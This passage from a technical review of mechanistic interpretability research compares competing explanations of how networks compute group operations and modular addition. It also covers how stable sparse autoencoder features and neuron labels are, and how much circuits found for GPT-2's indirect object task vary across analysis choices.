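The causal interventions were less informative. Stander and colleagues had changed their networks in several ways and found the effects that the coset account predicts. Wu and colleagues repeated the changes on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm. Yet the changes had similar effects:

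| Change | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Stander and colleagues thought the absolute-value result was especially strong evidence because replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss, which the matrix account didn't predict. But the loss fell in the modulo-53 networks too. Wu and colleagues explain this by writing ReLU(s) as (s + |s|)/2. In a ρ-set network, the s/2 terms cancel when we sum over the neurons, so using |s| instead of ReLU doubles every score, which makes an accurate network more confident.

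### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues therefore tested the accounts another way. They reasoned that if we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. They wrote a verifier, a program that takes a network and an explanation of it and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A false explanation can lower this minimum but cannot raise it above the true accuracy.

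The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It works out how far ahead the correct answer is in that network, then calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. For example, if the correct answer leads by 10 and no score differs by more than 4, it must still lead by at least 2 in the real network. The bound is the share of input pairs for which this reasoning guarantees the correct answer.

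In an ideal ρ-set network the correct answer has the same lead for every pair of inputs, so the verifier can find it by running the network once. With m neurons and n group elements, brute force takes time proportional to mn³, and the verifier takes time proportional to mn². On 100 networks trained on S₅, the average results were:

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
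| ρ-set explanation, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set explanation, the 55% of networks that fit it on inspection | 91.7% | not reported separately |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |

The ρ-set bound was usually close to either 0% or 100%, and was at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The times don't include finding the explanation, which the researchers had to do separately for each network.

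Many of the failures occurred either because the vector w varied between neurons or because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Networks in which w varied also tended to have a higher loss. The ρ-set explanation failed more often for the group A₅, where it didn't fit 78% of networks.

The coset explanation gave no useful bound for any network, because many different weights add up to 0 on the right coset and the verifier has to allow for the worst of them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier may have been too pessimistic and that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. They built no separate verifier for the matrix account, which doesn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

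This kind of proof helps compare explanations that use different variables, because it always bounds the same quantity, the network's accuracy. Interchange-intervention accuracy, by contrast, depends on how a researcher matches variables to neurons. But a good bound doesn't show that an explanation is unique, and the ρ-set verifier gave no meaningful bound on the loss.

### A common algorithm for modular addition

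Researchers had a similar disagreement about addition modulo n, where counting returns to 0 after n − 1, as on a clock face. Neel Nanda and colleagues described a "Clock" mechanism, in which the network places each number on a circle and adds the two angles. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then described a "Pizza" mechanism, in which the network averages the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is at the centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, although their sum is different, so a Pizza network needs several circles, each with the numbers arranged differently.

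*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both mechanisms are versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Numbers with the same remainder form a coset, so each remainder narrows the answer to one coset.

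A network can do something similar with neurons whose input is a wave. In addition modulo 66, a wave with frequency 11 equals 1 at 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6, so it picks out a coset exactly. Modulo 67 has no useful cosets, but a wave with the same frequency is 1 at 0, about 0.996 at 6 and about 0.98 at 12. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. Each wave narrows down the answer, and several waves with different frequencies together identify it.

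They tested this in several types of network with one to four layers. In many of these, replacing the neurons with fitted waves kept accuracy at 100%, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complex formula. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of n, as their theory predicted. Like Wu and colleagues, they found that the input weights contain one-dimensional projections of the representation matrices, not the matrices themselves.

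*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports that both kinds of transformer contain both mechanisms, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions later. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the first-layer activity as either a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface) or a disc, and shows that the disc is a linear projection of the torus. The disc can be calculated from the torus but not the reverse, so the disc is a coarsening of the torus rather than a recoding.

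The common algorithm is partly a result of describing the networks in broad terms. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that any wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so the main evidence is that the neurons are waves and that the number of frequencies grows as predicted. The shared description also leaves out the difference between adding angles and averaging points, which matters for explaining why a particular circle fails for opposite numbers.

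McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations. Even if the conjecture is true, the proof results for S₅ suggest that cosets alone won't explain how the neurons work together.

### Are the accounts rivals?

The matrix and coset accounts were rivals as complete explanations, since Stander and colleagues denied that the networks multiply matrices. But both can be largely right if they describe the network at different levels of detail. We can see this by rearranging the ρ-set formula. The score for z depends on the hidden layer only through the matrix

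ρ(x)Kρ(y)

where K is a fixed matrix determined by w and the ρ-set. If K were a negative multiple of the identity matrix, the scores would be exactly proportional to the traces. The matrix account is therefore a good approximation of what the hidden layer does as a whole. But no single neuron receives the matrix ρ(x). Each receives one number from x, which depends only on the coset that x belongs to, as the coset account claims.

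The matrix and coset accounts are not translations of each other, because a group can have representations without having useful cosets, as with addition modulo 113. They also fail Sun and Toneva's proposed test for equivalent interpretations, since a network could implement the matrix algorithm without implementing the coset algorithm.

Some claims about individual neurons hold even in networks that no account fully explains. Wu and colleagues found both single representations and constant values on cosets in all the networks they examined, including those that the ρ-set explanation didn't fit. These claims are therefore more stable than any of the three claims about how the neurons combine.

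## Sparse autoencoders: different feature sets for the same activations

In the group networks, claims about single neurons held up best. But many neurons in language models are polysemantic, so a team at Anthropic (2023) and many other researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a new set of features from a layer's activations.

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features. Researchers can therefore change the high-level variables while keeping the network and its inputs fixed, and check which causal claims still hold.

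### How an SAE is trained

An SAE takes the activations h at one place in a network and computes a longer list of numbers z, one per feature. It then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = σ(Eh + b)  
ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and σ is ReLU. Each column of D is a direction in the activation space, and each number in z is the amount of that direction to add. The columns together form the dictionary. Training reduces the squared error between h and ĥ while keeping most of z at zero. The original way to do this is to add a penalty to the loss:

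loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sum of the entries of z)

TopK SAEs keep only the k largest entries for each token (a word or part of a word). BatchTopK SAEs apply the same limit on average across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. None of these methods takes into account how later layers use the activations, so an SAE can rebuild the activations well without finding the variables those layers use.

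Researchers choose the dictionary size, how sparse z should be, and a random seed, which sets the initial weights. All three choices affect which features the SAE learns.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can divide one feature into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) trains SAEs on a transformer that writes molecules as strings of characters. One feature activates much more on fluorine atoms attached to aromatic carbons (such as those in a benzene ring) than on other fluorine atoms. A smaller dictionary might have a single feature for all fluorine. If both kinds of fluorine affect the model's next prediction in the same way, a causal claim about the single feature survives the split. If they don't, the single feature combines variables with different effects,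 as total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL.

In feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues studied in 2024, a narrow feature replaces a broader one on some inputs. Suppose a model represents the word "short" as s + t, where s is a direction for words that start with S and t is a direction for this particular word. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. With separate features for s and t, the SAE needs two active entries of 1 each, which add 2 to the penalty's sum. With one feature along s + t, it needs a single entry of about 1.41. Training may favour the combined feature because it adds less to the penalty. The feature for words that start with S then activates on "small" and "sand" but not on "short".

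The exception for "short" comes from the dictionary, and the model's activations still contain s. A researcher who switches off the S feature will find that nothing changes on "short", and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the word's first letter.

### Do the same features come back?

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would find a canonical set of units, a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) tests this in two ways. The first is to move features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE when added, so its list must have been incomplete. Others behaved like features it already had and could replace them.

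Leask and colleagues trained "meta-SAEs", which are SAEs trained on the dictionary directions of another SAE. Features in the large dictionaries often turned out to be combinations of features from a smaller one. Switching off one of these features is equivalent to changing several of the smaller dictionary's variables at once. A larger dictionary can fill gaps in a smaller one, but its features aren't necessarily more basic. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size to suit the task, or looking for canonical units by some other method.

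Even at a fixed size, SAEs trained with different random seeds can learn substantially different sets of features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed this in 2025 by matching the features of SAEs trained on the same model and data. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which features recur across seeds in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the 768-dimensional residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. All the runs used the same activations in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights.

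Gerasimov and colleagues counted a feature as present in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). Random directions would rarely meet this threshold, because in a space with 768 dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call these two groups stable and unstable. This report uses "recurring" and "non-recurring" instead, because a feature can recur without supporting a stable causal claim.

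The shares depended on the kind of SAE and on its sparsity:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variation in activations reproduced | Non-recurring features | Recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
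| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Among the TopK SAEs, allowing more active features improved the reconstruction but made the features less reproducible. The JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features captured as much of the variation as the TopK SAE with 80, but had about a third as many features that failed to recur. Longer training helped, but even with ten billion tokens of training data, about 8% of features in the main set-up failed to recur.

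Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of recurring and non-recurring features by switching off features from each group, putting the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token. They switched off four non-recurring features for every recurring one because non-recurring features are active less often, on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Removing the recurring features still worsened predictions much more. Recurring features also tended to have broader meanings. Automatic explanations used the word "phrase" for 32.0% of recurring features and 4.1% of non-recurring ones, and "substring" for 11.3% of recurring features and 38.9% of non-recurring ones.

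This is good evidence that the recurring features carry most of what GPT-2 needs for ordinary text. However, the test averages over many tokens, and a feature for an unusual string of letters could still matter a great deal on the few inputs that contain it.

The non-recurring features covered roughly the same subspace in each run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with synthetic data, using 80 features that pointed in general directions and 20 that all lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs recovered much of the plane. When many directions share a plane, training can settle on different ones in each run.

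A claim about one non-recurring feature may therefore have no counterpart in the next run, while a claim about the whole subspace could survive, much as the recodings within blocks did in the theorem by Zaghw and colleagues. But by the researchers' measure, the non-recurring features in GPT-2 spread over about 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions (roughly 450 to 500), so the subspace is too large to stand for a particular concept. The researchers also don't claim that this mechanism explains every non-recurring feature.

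Researchers repeated the sparse autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features recurred, but automatic explanations of the features could still score highly. So a plausible description is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned, and checking whether the feature recurs can catch some mistakes that people would miss by relying on the description.

### Recovery by layer in the molecular transformer

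Dictionary size and layer both affect recovery, as Varadi and colleagues found in their six-layer molecular transformer. They trained SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 features on each layer, then looked for each feature of a smaller dictionary in a larger one. They used a stricter threshold than Gerasimov and colleagues, a cosine similarity above 0.9, which is an angle of less than about 26 degrees. These are the shares of features they recovered:

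| Layer | 2,048 to 4,096 | 2,048 to 8,192 | 4,096 to 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% | 46.6% | 22.7% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 71.8% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 49.2% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 38.4% | 65.2% |
| 4 | 45.1% | 27.3% | 60.7% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 26.7% | 52.8% |

From layer 1 onwards, recovery fell with depth and was lowest for the largest jump in dictionary size. Many features in the deeper layers had a close but not exact match. In layer 3, for example, the best matches between the two larger dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.91. We would expect this if broad features had split into narrower ones, but Varadi and colleagues did not check whether they had. Some of the mismatches may also come from different random starts rather than from dictionary size.

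Layer 0 is an exception, because most of its features failed to recur. Yet when the researchers replaced the model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the model wrote valid molecules more than 97% of the time, for every layer and dictionary size. Dictionaries that share few features can evidently preserve the information the model needs to write a valid molecule.

### The same direction can have a different effect

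A feature recurs if another dictionary contains almost the same direction. A causal claim about the feature is stable only if intervening on its counterpart also has the claimed effect. Recurrence doesn't guarantee this, because switching off a feature subtracts its direction multiplied by its activation, and that activation depends on the rest of the dictionary.

Two dictionaries can contain exactly the same feature direction and still give different results when that feature is switched off. Suppose both contain the direction s for words that start with S, but one also has a direction t for the word "short", while the other has the combined direction s + t. On "short", switching off the S feature removes s from the activations with the first dictionary. It removes nothing with the second, because the combined feature is active instead of the S feature.

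Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, measured how much such effects vary in AION-1, a transformer trained on more than 200 million astronomical objects. One of the model's inputs is a map of where a survey's software detected a source of light. Moving this map by 25 pixels, without changing the image, lowered the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by a median of 79%.

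Kendiukhov then tried to undo the fall by adding a vector to the activations in one of the model's middle layers. The simplest vector was the difference between the average activations with a correct map and with a displaced one. Others came from 15 BatchTopK dictionaries with different sizes, levels of sparsity and seeds. For each dictionary, Kendiukhov combined the features that were most selective for the correct map. Every vector had the same length, which Kendiukhov fixed in advance because a large enough random vector can also raise the estimate. Here is how much of the fall each method reversed:

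| Source of the vector | Share of the fall reversed |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| Worst of the 15 SAEs | 26.0% |
| Median SAE | 52.2% |
| Difference between averages | 64.3% |
| Principal component analysis | 68.1–73.4% |
| Best of the 15 SAEs | 74.7% |

(Principal component analysis describes data using the directions in which it varies most. Its result depended on the number of components.)

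All 15 dictionaries beat the random direction, so the claim that some direction in AION-1 represents a detected source and affects its brightness estimate holds for all of them. How strongly the selected features control the estimate varies, even between dictionaries that differ only in their seed. With 2,048 features and 32 active at a time, three seeds gave 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. That range of 18.4 percentage points is larger than the gap between the median SAE and the difference-of-averages method, so someone who trained only one SAE could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about which method was better.

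Better reconstruction didn't mean better steering either. The dictionary with the smallest reconstruction error reversed 53.5% of the fall. The best one for steering had nearly three times that error, and only about a tenth of its features were ever active. These results cover one model and one behaviour. The vectors also combined several features, and part of the variation may come from how those features were chosen, so the experiment doesn't show how much the effect of a single matched feature would change.

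### Features for a single word

To compare individual features, researchers need a way to decide which ones correspond. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used features that each represent a single token, such as one word. They found these features by comparing each dictionary direction with the vectors the language model uses for its tokens. They then switched each feature off wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for its token.

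In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and dictionary, removing these features lowered the token's score more than removing random features of similar activity. To check whether removing any direction resembling the token's vector would have the same effect, the researchers also matched the random features for that resemblance. The difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

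They also used the model's own output step to convert its intermediate activations into predictions. In the table, an SAE layer has a later effect if removing its single-token features significantly changed the prediction at any later layer. A token counts as recovered if its rank at the same layer stayed within about twice its rank before the removal.

| Language model | Family of SAEs | Layers where the score fell significantly | Layers with a later effect | Features whose token recovered |
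|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

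The LlamaScope features look much less important inside the model, since other features seem to compensate when one is missing. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the SAE family, but the contrast could come from the language models instead, because they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other families only on Gemma models. In their abstract, they nonetheless describe the comparison as using the same base model.

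The Gemma comparisons are fairer because both families were trained on the same model. On Gemma-2-2B the two families gave similar results, but on Gemma-3-1B the fall was significant in twice as many layers with BatchTopK as with GemmaScope. The researchers also matched 627 pairs of features from the two families by token. Removing the BatchTopK feature tended to affect later layers more than removing the GemmaScope feature, and to affect the token's final rank slightly more.

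GemmaScope uses JumpReLU, which could have explained the difference. But when TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of the same size were trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the JumpReLU features had the larger effect this time. The remaining possible explanations include the training data, the dictionary size and other training details.

The direction of the effect is thus fairly stable, but its size varies. The effects were also often small. In the last quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers, removing a BatchTopK feature lowered the token's score by 0.182 on average, which reduces its odds by about 17% if the other scores stay the same. In the first quarter, the average drop was only 0.006, but removing features there disrupted later layers much more.

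### Going back to neurons

Researchers who use neurons as the variables don't have to choose a dictionary size, sparsity level or SAE seed, because the neurons are fixed once the network is trained. Arora and colleagues found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs, which removes one reason for preferring SAEs, but researchers still need to be able to say what each neuron does.

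Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that they usually can. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, according to IBTimes UK, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

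When researchers first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% are easy to interpret in a version that has the same size and training data but ordinary improvements to the architecture. The difficulty may therefore have come partly from the design of early networks rather than from any general need to mix concepts.

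For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. In 2023, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns against treating 1.7% and the estimate of about 90% for Qwen3-32B as a like-for-like improvement, because the latter comes from a different model and treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In the Qwen audit, another 7% or so had two related functions and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

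These are the percentages of neurons that someone can describe with one main meaning. They don't measure whether changing a neuron has the effect its description implies. Nanda objects that even if researchers can explain some of what a neuron does, they can't easily guarantee that they have found everything it does, including in combination with other neurons.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) come closer to the causal question in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They study the small circuits in which a neuron takes part and group the neuron's uses into "modes" according to these circuits. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They also compare neurons with random directions, a control needed for any claim that neurons are special.

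The most direct causal evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's alignment blog. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron by what this vector contributes to the output, and test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

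One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who looks only at the inputs could call this neuron polysemantic because the facts are unrelated, while one who looks at the output could say that it has a single function. Both accounts describe the same low-level variable but use different high-level variables. An existing automatic description, based on when the neuron activates, didn't mention "John".

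The output label is more useful for predicting the effect of switching the neuron off. It implies that the model should become less likely to write "John" in both contexts. The input label is better for predicting when the neuron will be active. So using neurons fixes which parts of the network a claim is about, but researchers still have to decide how to summarise what those parts do.

Neurons also work for control, at least in the open-weight models that Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons using examples of what activated them, descriptions, and readings of their outputs. Adding these neurons' output vectors steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The same approach was usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a good variable for steering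 isn't always the best one for detection.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model recalled a fact incorrectly, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A researcher might correctly label one of these neurons and still be wrong to say that the model's answer depends on it alone.

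## Indirect objects in GPT-2: one behaviour under thousands of analysis settings

Researchers who want to explain a whole behaviour, rather than label single neurons or features, often look for a circuit. Kevin Wang and colleagues found one of the best-known circuits by hand in GPT-2 small. It handles the indirect object task, in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. The task has since become a standard test for programs that find circuits automatically, and several groups have used it to check whether two careful researchers studying the same behaviour in the same network would report the same causes.

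### How circuit discovery works

The search starts from a graph of the network. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. One component connects to another if the second can read what the first added to the residual stream. Counting each head's three inputs separately, there are 32,491 connections.

The researcher also needs a corrupted version of each prompt, which has the same form but lacks the information that determines the answer. For "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the corrupted prompt might be "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which has no right answer because no name repeats. To test a connection, the researcher runs the original prompt but gives that one connection the value it has on the corrupted prompt.

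ACDC, an algorithm that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works backwards from the output and removes every connection whose replacement changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once, then keep the connections with the largest estimated effects. Finally, the researcher tests the circuit by replacing everything outside it. The circuit is faithful if the output stays close to the full model's.

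Researchers have to make several choices along the way:

| Choice | Common options | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Heads, neurons or features; whole outputs or single connections | The variables |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, or the value on another prompt | The intervention |
| Metric | The right name's lead over the wrong one, or the whole prediction | The effect to explain |
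| Size | A number of connections, or a threshold | How much of the graph the researcher reports |
| Search method and sample of prompts | ACDC or gradients; which names | How accurately the researcher estimates each effect |

Only the choice of units changes the low-level variables. Size, search method and sample affect only the measurement, though sometimes greatly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's effect varies so much between inputs that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits.

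Changing the replacement value or the metric changes the causal question, even when the variables stay the same. For example, Yavuz set 12 neurons in the language model Qwen3-0.6B to zero, which reduced the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing the same neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly constant across questions. The model's performance depends on these neurons being active, but there is no sign that they help it distinguish one capital from another.

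In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's lead for the right name. With other methods, the score could rise above 100% or fall below 0%.

Even the order of averaging can change the score. Suppose the right name leads by 4 on one prompt and 1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 2 in the circuit. If we average the leads first, both averages are 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

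Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which don't vary between inputs. The circuit therefore needs this connection if researchers test it by setting its value to zero, which removes the positions, but not if they replace its value with the identical one from another input. Three search algorithms had seemed to get this circuit partly wrong because they used values from other inputs, while researchers had defined the correct circuit using zeros. Once the definitions matched, all three algorithms found it exactly. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), changing the replacement method can also reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

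### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

Mahale (*Explanation Multiplicity*, 2026) measured how much these choices matter together. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work. Mahale reasons that a circuit is useful for this documentation only if a second analyst with the same system and tools would report something compatible.

Mahale varied seven settings on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small: the search objective, the replacement method, the kind of corrupted prompt, the metric, the size threshold, the form of the prompt and the sample of prompts. All the options came from published work, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main analysis. One search objective crashed every time, which reduced the planned 18,480 combinations to 15,840. In 8,279 of these, the size threshold selected no circuit, leaving 7,561. One metric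 accounted for 52% of the remaining circuits, although only a quarter of the planned combinations used it.

Every search used the same 32,491 connections, so the low-level variables never changed. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit is spread.

The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. Suppose three analysts report "early layers" and two report "late layers". Of the ten possible pairs, three agree on "early" and one agrees on "late", so the other six disagree and the flip rate is 60%.

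Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. With nine possible statements, the highest it could have been is about 89%. These are the shares of circuits that led to each statement:

| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The two most common statements place the behaviour at opposite ends of the network, in the early or the late layers. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and "early" usually accompanied a widely spread circuit, while "late" accompanied a sparse one. This suggests that circuit size explains much of the disagreement.

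Size also affects how much two circuits can overlap. In the median pair, only 4% of the connections in at least one of the two circuits were in both. By this measure, a circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller.

Mahale tested how much each setting contributed to the flip rate. Using the same metric for every comparison reduced the rate to 59.4%, and fixing any other single setting left it above 70%. Circuit size mattered much more. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, which is still above the 20% threshold set in advance but much lower than the headline figure.

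The remaining disagreement varied with circuit size. With the full statements, circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections always agreed with others of the same size, but 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed at each smaller size.

When size was held fixed in the same way, random circuits had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the discovered circuits were more stable and must carry some information about the network. Random circuits had appeared more stable when Mahale pooled all the sizes, because those with 1,000 or more connections include every component and always get the same statement.

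The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m.

### Do different circuits compute different things?

Low overlap between the circuits would matter less if they all carried out the same computation, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports such a case. In its copying task, a model reads five words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and must predict the sixth. The researchers varied how common the words were and used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models.

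In the largest model, two circuits found with words of different frequency shared only about 37% of their connections, but circuits from repeated searches with words of the same frequency shared barely more, about 39%. Connections that ACDC selected for just one of the five conditions still improved accuracy in the other four 81% to 97% as much as in that one. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered nearly all the circuits' accuracy. Swapping activity between prompts with rare and common words also worked as well as swapping it between prompts with words of similar frequency.

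To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to recall a memorised answer. Separate tests confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, while circuits from repeated searches on one rule shared 79%. The parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

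The choice of units also affected accuracy. The researchers tested the connections common to all five conditions, first alone and then with every other outgoing connection of the same components. Adding those connections, which makes whole components the units, raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. A test on whole components can therefore make an incomplete set of connections look like a nearly complete circuit.

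Mahale argues that the GPT-2 circuits, by contrast, are not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, hardly more than expected if their successes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

I think this is weak evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, close to guessing between two names, so we wouldn't expect two of them to succeed on the same prompts. The largest were right about 95% of the time, and two of those could have a kappa near 0 because their few mistakes fall on different prompts.

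The two studies can therefore both be right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied little except word frequency, and in all but the smallest model every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale varied seven settings at once, included circuits that could barely do the task, and used gradient-based searches. When the Pythia researchers tried one such search at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, its circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the accuracy in the larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC.

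However, the Pythia results don't support claims about location. If two circuits carry out the same computation but one lies mostly in early layers and the other mostly in late layers, the claim "this behaviour depends on early layers" would still hold for only one of them.

Inaccurate circuits can't explain all the low overlap in GPT-2 either. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a second circuit with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. They found two circuits that each solved the indirect object task perfectly with every other connection set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%.

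Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are active in the model's ordinary operation, but their own removal test complicates this. Removing either circuit from the full network leaves over 90% of the other's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to about 46%, no better than guessing. The two circuits are therefore not independent backups like components M and N in the earlier example. Each can do the task alone, but this doesn't show that the full network uses either in that form.

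Whether a connection was indispensable also depended on how the task was defined. A circuit of just three connections was 86.7% accurate. With all three excluded, the search found no accurate circuit for the whole task, but it did find accurate circuits when run separately for each order of the names.

### Testing every subset

If a set of components is small enough, researchers can test every combination instead of relying on a search. Yavuz did this with groups of 12 neurons in three language models. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but researchers can make the model answer "Simba" by copying in the neurons' activations from a question about who the main character is.

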